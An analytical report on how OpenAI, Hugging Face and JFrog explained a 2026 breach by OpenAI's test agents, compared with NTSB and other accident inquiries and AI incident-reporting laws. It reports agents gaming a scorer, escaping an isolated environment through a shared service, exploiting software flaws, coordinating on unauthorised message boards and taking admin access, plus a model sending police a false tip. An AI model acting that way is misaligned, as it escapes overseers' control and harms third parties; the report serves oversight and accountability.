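Dubach argues that changes like these would show a failure in public reporting only if they were made silently. This is a sensible rule, and OpenAI did date its updates. But a dated update can only correct what a company has said, so it doesn't help readers notice what the company left out. OpenAI also never marked the sentence about discovering the activity as misleading.

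To tell a correction from a defence, it also helps to ask whether the company could have known better at the time and whether its first account made it look better.

| First version | Later version | Could the company have known? | Did the first version help it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face did not know which model had attacked it | OpenAI's models | No | No |
| The models wanted the test solutions | They mainly wanted to fool the scorer | Only after reading many transcripts | Not much |
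| One model was a "pre-release model" | It was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release | Yes | No, it sounded more alarming |
| OpenAI discovered the activity internally | It learned of the attack from Hugging Face | Yes | Yes |
| The test ran in a "highly isolated environment" | Agents had repeatedly got out through a shared service | Partly | Yes |

OpenAI's correction about the "pre-release model" also shows how a carefully worded sentence can mislead people. The company wrote on 28 July that no models "planned for upcoming release" were involved in exploiting Hugging Face. This was true because GPT-5.6 Sol, which was involved, had already come out that month. Fortune (2026) then reported that OpenAI said none of the models involved were intended for public release, which was wrong about GPT-5.6 Sol.

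Some of the August report is still defensive. It describes OpenAI's tests in a heading as run "in a secure environment", and it calls the incident an "outlier scenario" caused by "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. But OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent. It had also chosen a test whose creators thought some of the tasks might be impossible. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

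The report's findings on training also make the description "outlier" hard to accept. In one training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed systems outside their task. Some succeeded this way and received a reward, which can reinforce the behaviour. More serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents also became more common. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this evidence, since no outsider could have produced it.

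OpenAI also stresses that the safeguards it uses for customers would have flagged much of the dangerous behaviour. Benoit would call this bolstering. It is also an admission that OpenAI had these safeguards and chose not to use them in the tests. That choice was partly legitimate, since a safeguard that blocks hacking would defeat a test of hacking ability. But this doesn't explain why nobody was running the automated monitors that read a model's reasoning, since they can raise an alarm without blocking anything.

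Readers of the report disagreed about its main lesson. IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) gives one reading in its title. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI had found a failure of alignment as much as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasised the missed warnings. A report that identifies several contributing factors should allow several readings. The July statement stressed how capable the models were, which mostly invited readers to conclude that the world needs better defences against such models.

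### The victim and the software maker

Hugging Face admitted its own weaknesses before anyone knew who the attacker was. In its first disclosure, it said that the agents had got in through two flaws in how it processed datasets, and that it had closed both. It had also added stricter controls and changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes, "any day of the week". The intrusion had spread over a weekend, so the change to alerts suggests that they had been slower to reach people at weekends, although Hugging Face did not say so directly. It also apologised for the disruption.

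Even this account included a lesson that served the company's interests. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack data. The company then switched to a freely available model and advised other companies to have one ready. Sharing such models is Hugging Face's business, but the advice still seems sound because any company could run into the same problem.

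JFrog said less about itself. *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) acknowledges that OpenAI's models exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory. Security Affairs counts nine flaws, while Willison (2026) found eight credited to OpenAI in the release notes. JFrog's post describes how quickly the company fixed the flaws, but not why its testing had missed them or how it would find the next ones sooner.

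JFrog's main claim is that the speed of repair is now the leading factor in security. Its August update praised OpenAI for running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. OpenAI's chronology gives this view little support. Fast repairs are good, but they can't protect anyone from a flaw that only the attacker has found. OpenAI had blocked the known route to administrator control by 6 July, and within two days the agents were online again through a separate flaw that neither company had known about.

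JFrog also pointed out that OpenAI was hosting Artifactory itself, which makes monitoring and updates harder, and that agents could exploit a credential left within their reach. Both points are fair. OpenAI had given its agents a shared credential, and they used it to create the first message board without exploiting any flaw. But both points concern OpenAI's part in the incident, which JFrog explained more fully than its own. OpenAI was more restrained, naming JFrog's product and the flaws without presenting JFrog as the culprit.

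### From containment to incident response

OpenAI's first remedies were mostly about containment. On 21 July, it announced stricter controls on its research systems, which it expected to slow research, and said it had reported the flaw in the package software. It added that the incident showed a need for better alignment and monitoring, but gave few details. OpenAI took stronger steps privately. The technical report says that it blocked ExploitGym from running on 20 July and stopped all training and use of the main research model on 25 July.

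By 26 August, OpenAI had a plan in four parts:

- Containment: several independent barriers now have to fail before a model can reach the internet.
- Monitoring: automated monitors must read the reasoning of models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, or more so, whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning (training by reward) or in tests.
- Alignment: OpenAI is training models to stop or ask for help when a task seems broken, and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.
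- Incident response: new rules cover when staff must escalate a concern, which teams respond and who can stop a test.

The July statement gave the least reason to expect the fourth part. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but a tool had already alerted staff two weeks before the breach, and they let the test continue. Under the new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The June alert was not a false alarm, so this rule could have prevented the breach if OpenAI had classed the alert as one of the most severe.

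Some of these remedies were still unfinished in August. OpenAI listed them under "Changes made", but wrote that it was still "developing" the tools to halt tests across the company and the framework for deciding what to escalate. It was also still reviewing why the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board. OpenAI had, however, paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. The pause is more convincing evidence of change, because few companies would accept such a delay just for appearances.

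OpenAI's account grew partly because of outside evidence. Hugging Face helped OpenAI discover its own role, and Hugging Face's records of the attack made it hard for OpenAI to understate the damage. JFrog was the first to identify the product. METR and Redwood corrected the stated motive using records that OpenAI gave them. But the most damaging facts, about the warnings in May and June and about training, came from OpenAI's own files. The remedies for monitoring and incident response depend on those facts.

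Legal pressure may have encouraged OpenAI to publish them, but it probably wasn't the main reason. OpenAI had mentioned its planned technical report by 29 July, several days before a group of states first wrote to the company.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July. Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, then spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They accepted no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis, worth about $400,000 by their estimate.

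| Subject | Terms of the investigation |
|---|---|
| Period | OpenAI set it as 26 June to 13 July; nearly all the data came from 7 July or later |
| Questions | Seven, agreed in advance |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, and 1.2 million message-board entries |
| Interviews | Nine OpenAI researchers |
| Main model | No access |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact any non-public information, except the general scope and terms |
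| Out of scope | Training, safeguards, the extent of the breach, OpenAI's own investigation and its remedies |

Nearly all of the seven questions were about the models: which ones took part, what they did, how they reasoned, and whether they collaborated or hid their actions. The investigators could not examine why staff let the test continue in June or why the tests resumed in July. OpenAI had more reason to leave out these decisions than any other contributing factor.

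OpenAI wrote about some of them itself, but Wijk and colleagues did not see its report before publication and could not check it. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's findings, but OpenAI's report describes it as one of the experts "retained to assist counsel", an arrangement that often helps companies keep such work confidential. The public therefore has an outside account of the models' actions but relies mostly on OpenAI for information about the company's own conduct.

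OpenAI requested the seventh question, which was whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. This could have shifted blame to the test's developers. The investigators found that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat, and that the developers thought 30–40% of the target programs could not be exploited in the intended way. But they also noted that OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents at once and given some of them enough budget to run for days.

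Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noticed that OpenAI had not published the instructions it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues, who investigated the attack, do not reproduce them either, but report that OpenAI clearly told each agent to use only one intended method. So unclear instructions are not a good explanation for the attack.

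OpenAI gave reasons for some of the limits. It said it had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. To protect its intellectual property, it redacted some details of how it had trained and used the model. It also said it could not reconstruct exactly when each action happened with the time and computing power available. It doesn't seem to have explained publicly why the period ended on 13 July, six days before agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

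Critics writing online thought the team was too small and its questions too narrow. They asked why it could not investigate the takeover of OpenAI's systems or the wider pattern of misbehaviour. Without access to the main model, the investigators could not test what it would have done in slightly different circumstances. They also had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of the transcripts. One critic argued that the report was not independent in any sense, because OpenAI could remove text from it and refuse the investigators access next time.

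The investigators were open about most of these problems. They warned that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the perspective of the agents it was studying, and that they could not rule out that it had deceived them. They also said that the text noted every OpenAI redaction that was important to their conclusions. But they had changed the report's emphasis and tone in some places after OpenAI commented on it, and readers can't tell which sentences used to be harsher.

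"Not independent in any sense" still seems too strong, because OpenAI allowed the report to contradict its explanation of the motive. But OpenAI gave up fairly little by doing so, since neither motive makes the company look better than the other. The redaction rule would have been tested more if the investigators had been free to criticise the decisions made in June and July.

Wijk and colleagues think the exercise "sets an excellent precedent" for outside investigations of misaligned AI. The best evidence for this is the access they got to records. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but invited the investigators back twice when its first datasets proved inadequate. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by looking for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit they received 1,196, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The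 extra visits led them to expand and revise the report significantly, so a report based on only the first two days would have been much weaker.

The precedent is less encouraging on scope, because other developers could cite it to keep their safeguards and their staff's decisions out of an inquiry. Anthropic has since agreed to broader terms for METR's review of the Irregular incidents. METR's work at OpenAI may have helped it negotiate those terms, but there is no direct evidence of this.

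### The state inquiries

State attorneys general can demand documents without OpenAI's agreement. In early August, attorneys general from 15 states asked the company to preserve its records of the breach and warned that it might have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws (State attorneys general, 2026). Stan (2026) reports in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* that all of them were Republicans, and describes such letters as the usual first step before a lawsuit. The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), which led the group, says they also asked OpenAI not to punish whistleblowers and to stop such tests until it could show that it could control them.

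The request to preserve records was useful. OpenAI cleared the original message board from the working system when it rebuilt Artifactory in July. It says it kept the old storage, and it has since quoted a note from 12 May, so at least some of the early record survives. METR and Redwood saw almost none of that early record. A state with a subpoena could ask for the rest, along with any messages about the warnings in May and June.

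Alabama announced a subpoena on 24 August, two days before OpenAI published its report. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) defined the intrusion partly by reference to OpenAI's July blog post. An inquiry that starts from a company's account could easily miss what the account left out, but this subpoena also covers anything "relating to" the events in the post, which should include the earlier warnings.

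California and Delaware, whose attorneys general are Democrats, followed in the autumn. California opened an investigation in September and announced a subpoena on 1 October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* adds that the inquiry covers the wider security risks of OpenAI's models as well as this breach. Delaware, which had approved OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure a year earlier, seems to be the latest state to act. Baker (2026) reported its subpoena on 2 November in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. None of these states seems to have published findings or sued OpenAI over the breach by early December.

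These inquiries have the power that METR and Redwood lacked, but their main purpose is to determine whether OpenAI broke the law. A settlement could resolve that question without any public explanation of the causes. Some of the officials also took a position early. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the Alabama Attorney General's Office's announcement of its subpoena, accused the company of a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards" before OpenAI had answered the subpoena.

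The states can also use what OpenAI has already published. Its admission that early signals "should have" led to a faster response would help anyone trying to show that it was careless. If that admission proves expensive for OpenAI, lawyers at other AI companies will probably make sure that their own reports say "could have" instead.

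## How do other industries investigate companies that defend themselves?

American accident investigators make it less legally risky for companies to admit mistakes, partly by keeping their own conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and serious accidents in other kinds of transport. It relies on the companies involved for technical help, but forbids them to explain the accident in public and reaches its conclusions without them. Investigators of cyber attacks in the United States and of harm to patients in England have tried other arrangements, which have different weaknesses.

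### The party system, step by step

Under the party system, companies involved in an accident assist the NTSB according to its rules. One practical reason for the system, according to NTSB's *The Party System*, is that about 400 employees have to investigate some 2,500 accidents and incidents a year. The rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) and in NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, the agreement that company representatives sign.

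1. The NTSB's investigator in charge chooses the parties. A company can join if its staff, products or activities were involved and it can supply people with useful technical knowledge. It has no right to join, unlike the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation.
2. The investigator keeps out lawyers, insurers and anyone who represents people with claims. Victims and their families cannot be parties either. Where practicable, a company may not send someone who was directly involved in the accident.
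3. The parties give the NTSB all the relevant information they have.
4. The company's experts join groups that collect facts, each led by an NTSB investigator. Every member signs the group's notes and can add objections, but the NTSB's group leader has the final say over the factual report.
5. Only the NTSB speaks publicly about the investigation. A party needs permission to release facts, and may not offer opinions about the cause until the NTSB adopts its final report.
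6. NTSB staff analyse the evidence without the parties, who can submit their own proposed causes and recommendations for the public record. The five board members then vote on the probable cause, as NTSB (2024) explains in its guidance on accidents.

The duty to share also covers a company's own investigation. If a party reviews its procedures because of the accident, it must tell the investigator in charge and hand over the findings, even if they contain legally privileged information. The company marks the privileged parts, and the NTSB decides whether they are relevant and whether the public needs to see them. This removes much of the advantage of having lawyers direct the review. The rule can't produce findings that nobody wrote down, but aircraft operators must keep every record and internal document about an accident until the NTSB says they can stop.

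Federal law also bars anyone from using any part of an NTSB report in a civil suit for damages over the accident. Otherwise a sentence about the cause could be worth a lot of money in court, and the parties would have more reason to fight over it than to help the investigation. But people suing a company can later use factual information from the investigation, and party representatives promise that their companies won't claim privilege over information they received by taking part.

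The NTSB can enter accident sites, take records and subpoena evidence. The maximum fine in the 2022 regulations is only $1,850. A company probably fears losing party status more than a fine, because it could no longer take part when investigators establish the facts.

### Tesla's own account

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, left its lane on a California highway and crashed at about 71 miles per hour, killing the driver, Walter Huang. Tesla became a party to the investigation and began publishing its own explanation within days, according to Fortune's *The Tesla Autopilot Crash Investigation* (2018). It first said that a damaged safety barrier had made the crash more severe, then that Autopilot had been on and the car had not detected Huang's hands on the wheel in the six seconds before the crash.

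The NTSB complained publicly. On 6 April its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, telephoned Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, to explain the rules and warn him that companies that break them usually lose their party status. Musk replied that Tesla wanted to stay, according to Sumwalt's letter recording their conversations (NTSB, 2018). Four days later, Tesla announced that the crash could only have happened if Huang "was not paying attention to the road". The NTSB removed Tesla from the investigation on 11 April, though Tesla remained a party to two others.

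Tesla said it had withdrawn. It called an agreement that kept information from the public for over a year "unacceptable", accused the NTSB of caring more about headlines than safety, and promised to complain to Congress. Its objection to the delay was partly reasonable, because the final report took 23 months and other people were driving with Autopilot during that time. But the NTSB can issue urgent recommendations before it finishes an investigation, and a party can warn its customers of a danger if the investigator approves the wording. Tesla's statement of 10 April did little to warn customers, since it mostly argued that the driver was at fault.

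The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), agreed with much of what Tesla had said.

| Factor | Tesla in 2018 | NTSB in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| The driver | Was not paying attention | Was distracted, probably by a phone game, and relied too much on Autopilot |
| The barrier | Its damage made the crash more severe | Its damage made his injuries more severe |
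| Autopilot's steering | Not given as a cause | Steered the car out of its lane because of the system's limitations |
| Autopilot's checks on the driver | Gave "multiple warnings" | Were ineffective, which let him become inattentive |

Tesla controlled the two factors it left out. In its April statement, Tesla repeated the family's account that Huang had found Autopilot unreliable at that location, and used this to argue that he should not have switched it on there. An engineer could have used the same information to ask why the system was unreliable at that spot and why it remained available.

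### Boeing's briefing

On 5 January 2024, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused exit) blew out of a Boeing 737 Max 9 over Portland, Oregon. Boeing signed the party agreement two days later. In March, the NTSB reminded the company to keep investigative information confidential. On 25 June, Elizabeth Lund, a senior Boeing quality executive, discussed the accident and its possible causes at a media briefing without the NTSB's knowledge.

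In a letter to Boeing, the NTSB wrote that some of what a Boeing executive had disclosed was either inaccurate or unknown to the agency (NTSB, 2024). If any of the unknown information was relevant, Boeing had also broken the rule against withholding information. The letter mentions a second Boeing executive, who had said that a separate incident had "nothing to do with design or manufacturing". The NTSB was still investigating that incident and had not ruled out either cause.

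The NTSB's *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024) announced the penalties. Boeing remained a party to the investigation and still had to follow the rules, but it lost most of the benefits, including access to the information the NTSB was producing. The NTSB said it would subpoena the company to appear at a hearing in August, where Boeing, unlike the other parties, could not question other participants. The NTSB also decided to give details of the disclosures to the Justice Department, which was already investigating whether Boeing had kept an earlier agreement with prosecutors.

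The sanction may have harmed safety, because one purpose of the party system is to give manufacturers early information so they can start repairs. The NTSB could still have passed on an urgent finding, but Boeing's engineers would have had less of the evidence.

Boeing apologised and promised to answer the NTSB's questions. In a statement quoted in FLYING's *NTSB Sanctions Boeing for Sharing Door Plug Blow Out Investigative Details*, Boeing said the comments were "intended to make clear our responsibility in the accident". Its reply was much more accommodating than Tesla's, and the briefing was not a denial.

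A company can accept responsibility for an accident and still suggest the wrong fix. The NTSB objected that Boeing had described the investigation as a search for the individual responsible for the work on the door plug. Such a search might end with somebody losing their job. In June 2025, the NTSB instead attributed the accident to Boeing's failure to adequately train, guide and oversee its factory workers. It also criticised the FAA's supervision of the company.

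### The Uber test car in Tempe

Five days before Huang's crash, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The parties to the investigation included Uber, Arizona's transport department and Volvo, which made the car.

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path. It recognised that a collision was imminent with 1.2 seconds left, but Uber had designed it not to brake hard when braking could no longer prevent a crash, even though a slower impact might have been less harmful. Uber had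 also deactivated Volvo's emergency braking during tests.

That left Vasquez, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop watching a system that usually works. She had completed the same route 73 times. Uber had removed the second operator from its cars and rarely reviewed recordings from the driver-facing camera.

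The three kinds of proceedings that followed had very different results.

| Proceeding | Result |
|---|---|
| NTSB investigation | Probable cause: the operator's failure to watch the road. Contributing factors: Uber's weak risk assessment, supervision and measures against complacency; the impaired pedestrian's decision to cross away from a crosswalk; Arizona's insufficient oversight |
| Criminal case | The operator admitted endangerment and received three years of supervised probation |
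| Civil claim | Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family |

Prosecutors decided in March 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The following year they charged Vasquez, the backup driver, with negligent homicide, and she pleaded guilty to a lesser offence in July 2023 (Shepardson, 2023, *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*). *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the *Arizona State Law Journal*, contrasts Uber's quick settlement with her long prosecution and raises the question of whether anyone in her position could reasonably be expected to respond instantly.

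Vasquez was not blameless, since Uber had forbidden operators to use phones while the car was moving. But she was also in Elish's moral crumple zone. The NTSB's report puts her there to a small degree too, because its statement of probable cause names only the operator, and a reader who stopped there would miss Uber's part. By contrast, the Mountain View report put Autopilot's steering and the driver's inattention in the same sentence.

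The recommendations corrected the emphasis. None concerned Vasquez, and only one of the six was for Uber:

- Two asked the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to require safety self-assessments from companies testing automated cars on public roads and to evaluate them. The companies' reports were still voluntary, and NHTSA did not evaluate them, according to NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*.
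- Two asked Arizona to make developers apply for permission with a plan for managing risks, and to have experts evaluate the applications. The state had created no such process in the 20 months between the crash and the report.
- One asked an association of state vehicle officials to encourage other states to do the same. Many states still lack such requirements, according to NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.
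- One asked Uber to finish introducing a safety management system, a formal process for finding and controlling risks. The NTSB closed this recommendation in April 2024, after another developer had acquired Uber's unit.

The NTSB can't force anyone to follow its recommendations, so Musk was right to call it "an advisory body". In July 2025, seven years after Herzberg's death, the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* still described states taking varied approaches with limited guidance from NHTSA.

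Some fixes were made before the report appeared. Uber put a second operator back in its cars, began monitoring operators' attention live and made Volvo's emergency braking available during tests. The city of Tempe removed a decorative brick pattern on the median that looked like a footpath leading to the road. A pedestrian might easily have taken it for a place to cross, but neither Uber nor the prosecutors had much reason to mention the pattern.

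### Microsoft and the Cyber Safety Review Board

The closest American equivalent for software was the Cyber Safety Review Board, whose creation President Biden ordered in 2021. Its members were government officials and private security experts. Like the NTSB, it was supposed to learn from serious incidents without punishing anyone.

Its best-known report, published in April 2024, covered a 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service. Hackers linked to China obtained a Microsoft signing key, which let them forge proof that they had logged in. They read the mail of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary. The review board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul.

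The board also criticised how Microsoft had explained the theft. In September 2023, the company said the key had probably leaked through a crash dump, a file that records a computer's memory when software fails. It listed the faults that had let this happen and said it had corrected them. Microsoft later realised it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key, and told the board in November that its public account was inaccurate. It corrected the account only on 12 March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked whether it would.

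For those months, customers had reason to believe that Microsoft had found out how the key was stolen and fixed the weakness, when nobody knew how the hackers had got it. The original explanation may have been an honest mistake, as early explanations often are. The delay in correcting it is harder to excuse because Microsoft already knew enough to tell the board. The correction also mattered for safety, because a company that doesn't know how a key was stolen needs to protect its keys against many kinds of theft.

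That June, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report. Microsoft also said it would tie part of its senior executives' pay to security. A review without legal powers can therefore have a considerable effect, at least on a company whose largest customers include the government that ordered it.

The board's weaknesses would have mattered more with a less cooperative company. It could not issue subpoenas, and it depended on part-time members who often worked for the industry it was reviewing. Its deputy chair was Heather Adkins of Google, a competitor of Microsoft, and another member took her place for this review. The board also never produced a review of the SolarWinds attack, which was a main reason it was created.

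In January 2025, the new administration dismissed all the board's members, along with those of other advisory committees in the Department of Homeland Security. The board had been investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies and never finished. The dismissals did not repeal the order that created the board, so the government could appoint new members, but the board does not appear to have published anything since.

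### Safe space in English hospitals

England protects what people tell investigators more strictly than the United States does. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which became independent in October 2023, examines failures in health care without assigning blame. It can enter premises, take documents and require people to answer questions. In return, the law forbids it to disclose most of the material it gathers, including what staff say in interviews, and makes unauthorised disclosure a crime. This protection is known as a "safe space".

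The protection has exceptions. Investigators can disclose what is necessary to deal with a serious and continuing risk to patients. Only the High Court can order disclosure, and only if the interests of justice outweigh the harm to future investigations and to patient safety. The published reports are also generally inadmissible in proceedings that decide civil or criminal liability.

The NTSB, by contrast, puts its factual reports on the public record, so anyone can check its conclusions against them. A nurse might speak more freely to the English investigators because her employer and the family's lawyers will not read the transcript, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the investigators overlooked something she said. The hospital's own copies of its records should stay available through the usual legal routes, so that the protection doesn't also hide what the hospital knew.

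The arrangement depends on people believing that the investigators are separate from those who punish. In July 2025, a government-commissioned review recommended moving the investigators into the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and can prosecute them. The law could keep the protection after such a move, but a nurse deciding whether to admit a mistake might not find that reassuring.

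### The dispute over no-blame inquiries

Companies can still influence an investigation they do not control. The research organisation RAND warned in *Safety in the Skies*, a 1999 review of the NTSB's aviation work, that the companies best placed to help investigators are often the ones victims will sue. These companies know which tests are likely to hurt them, and investigators may depend on them to interpret the results. RAND recommended that the NTSB make more use of independent experts from universities and government laboratories.

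The parties can partly check each other, since Volvo has no reason to let Uber blame Volvo's brakes. This works badly when every party would rather leave something out. In the invented clinic case, the developer, the vendor and the clinics would all have been in the same group, and none of them would have gained by mentioning the key that opened every patient's record. A patient's representative might have asked about it immediately. The rule against admitting victims exists to keep litigation out, but Lawline's *Who Gets to Talk*, an advertisement for a legal course, treats the rule as still open to debate. Investigators could compromise by letting victims submit questions without seeing confidential evidence.

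Victims have a stronger complaint about safe space. A family may want to know who decided to send their mother home, and that person may have explained the decision only to the investigators. Action against Medical Accidents, a British charity for harmed patients, opposed the secrecy for similar reasons. English hospitals have a separate legal duty to tell patients when something has gone seriously wrong, but if a hospital isn't honest, the family may have to sue or hope that a coroner uncovers the same facts.

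Critics also worry that a no-blame inquiry lets companies escape the consequences of decisions they knew were dangerous. Defenders usually reply that safety and liability inquiries can run separately. An NTSB investigation doesn't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges or a family from suing. It normally has priority over other federal inquiries, except when a crime is suspected, and the NTSB can share facts with other agencies. The ban on using its reports in damages suits doesn't extend to criminal trials, though ordinary rules of evidence may still keep a report out.

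Safety investigations are never completely separate from legal action. Boeing's breach of the NTSB's party rules reached the Justice Department's fraud section, and facts a company gives to safety investigators can later help the people suing it, which probably makes some companies less candid. The NTSB can tolerate that better than the Cyber Safety Review Board could, because the NTSB can issue a subpoena when a company doesn't cooperate.

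In Tempe, the separate inquiries gave the public a much better explanation of the crash than the criminal case alone would have. Accountability was still unequal, because prosecutors charged only the operator. The NTSB's refusal to assign blame did not cause that outcome, since prosecutors had cleared Uber eight months before the NTSB's report came out. Anyone who thinks Uber escaped too lightly has a better argument for changing the law on corporate responsibility than for asking safety investigators to do the work of prosecutors.

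## What would an AI incident investigation need?

An investigation would need evidence from every company involved, an investigator who decides what to examine, and someone to check the fixes afterwards. Current AI laws mostly require companies to report incidents to a regulator. They do much less to establish the causes, especially when several companies contributed, and they probably didn't cover most of the 2026 break-ins by models being tested.

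### What the law requires now

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that has already caused harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or a violation of fundamental rights. The provider of a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, normally has 15 days to report one. The deadline is shorter for some incidents, according to Sidhu and colleagues: ten days after a death and two days after a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A company that deploys the system must also tell the provider and the authorities.

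These duties have little effect yet, because the EU postponed the main rules for high-risk systems in July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and 2 August 2028 for those inside products that have their own safety laws. Provisions that the EU did not postpone began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The article on incident reports seems to be one of them, but it applies to few systems until the high-risk rules start.

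Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty since August 2025 to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A year later, the office gained the power to demand documents and evaluate models. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the July amendments also made the office the sole supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. But the Act largely excludes testing before a model goes on the market, and many of the 2026 incidents happened at that stage.

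California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If somebody is at imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most reportable incidents involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

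The failures in Irregular's test environment probably met none of these definitions. Nobody was hurt, and Anthropic found no sign that its models had hidden what they did. The Hugging Face breach is harder to classify because OpenAI's agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and lawyers could argue at length about whether that made a catastrophe more likely. Whitford (2026) identified the same problem in August in *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response*, noting that lawmakers had no clear answer to serious testing incidents that pose no imminent catastrophic risk.

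New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition, as Sidhu and colleagues note. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect on the same date. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, from 2028.

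| Law | In force | Who must report | Must another party report too? | Does anyone have to publish the causes? | Can an outsider compel evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | Provider | Yes, the deployer | No | Yes, regulators can |
| EU, most powerful general-purpose models | August 2025 | Developer | No | No | Yes, the AI Office can |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Developer | No | No, only anonymised yearly summaries | Not through the reporting rules |
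| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Large developer | Apparently not | Apparently not | Apparently not through the reporting rules |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Large developer | Apparently not | Apparently not | Auditors examine developers every year from 2028 |

California's form requires little information. The developer gives the date, explains why the event qualifies, describes it briefly and says whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer doesn't have to explain the cause or name anyone else who contributed. A vendor such as Irregular doesn't have to report, so the regulator has no second account to compare with the developer's.

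The US federal government has asked for more, but no law backs the request. In October, a White House task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put a defence official in charge of designing the process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Voluntary guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA published that month also covers near-misses, events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but did not become one. The guidance leaves severity scoring for future work. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed dividing responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as another remaining task.

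A reporting deadline doesn't help if nobody notices the incident. In July, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during a test. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected it in late September and the police heard about it in early October. Anthropic could have met a 15-day deadline that started at discovery and still left the police with the false tip for more than two months.

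### What METR proposed

A week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach, METR published a proposal for outside investigations of AI misbehaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the plan. Developers would log every incident in which an agent clearly acted against people's intentions, and independent researchers would lead the investigations of the worst ones, or at least review them in depth. METR had already collected 44 incidents through its own survey of AI companies.

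The researchers would establish which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning changed, and whether they deceived people or worked together. They would also look for the origin of the behaviour in training and judge whether the developer's planned repairs would deal with it. For this, METR wants them to have:

- complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct what happened
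- interviews with the developer's staff
- the models involved, which the researchers would run themselves in similar situations
- searches of the training data, for example to count how often similar incidents happened during training

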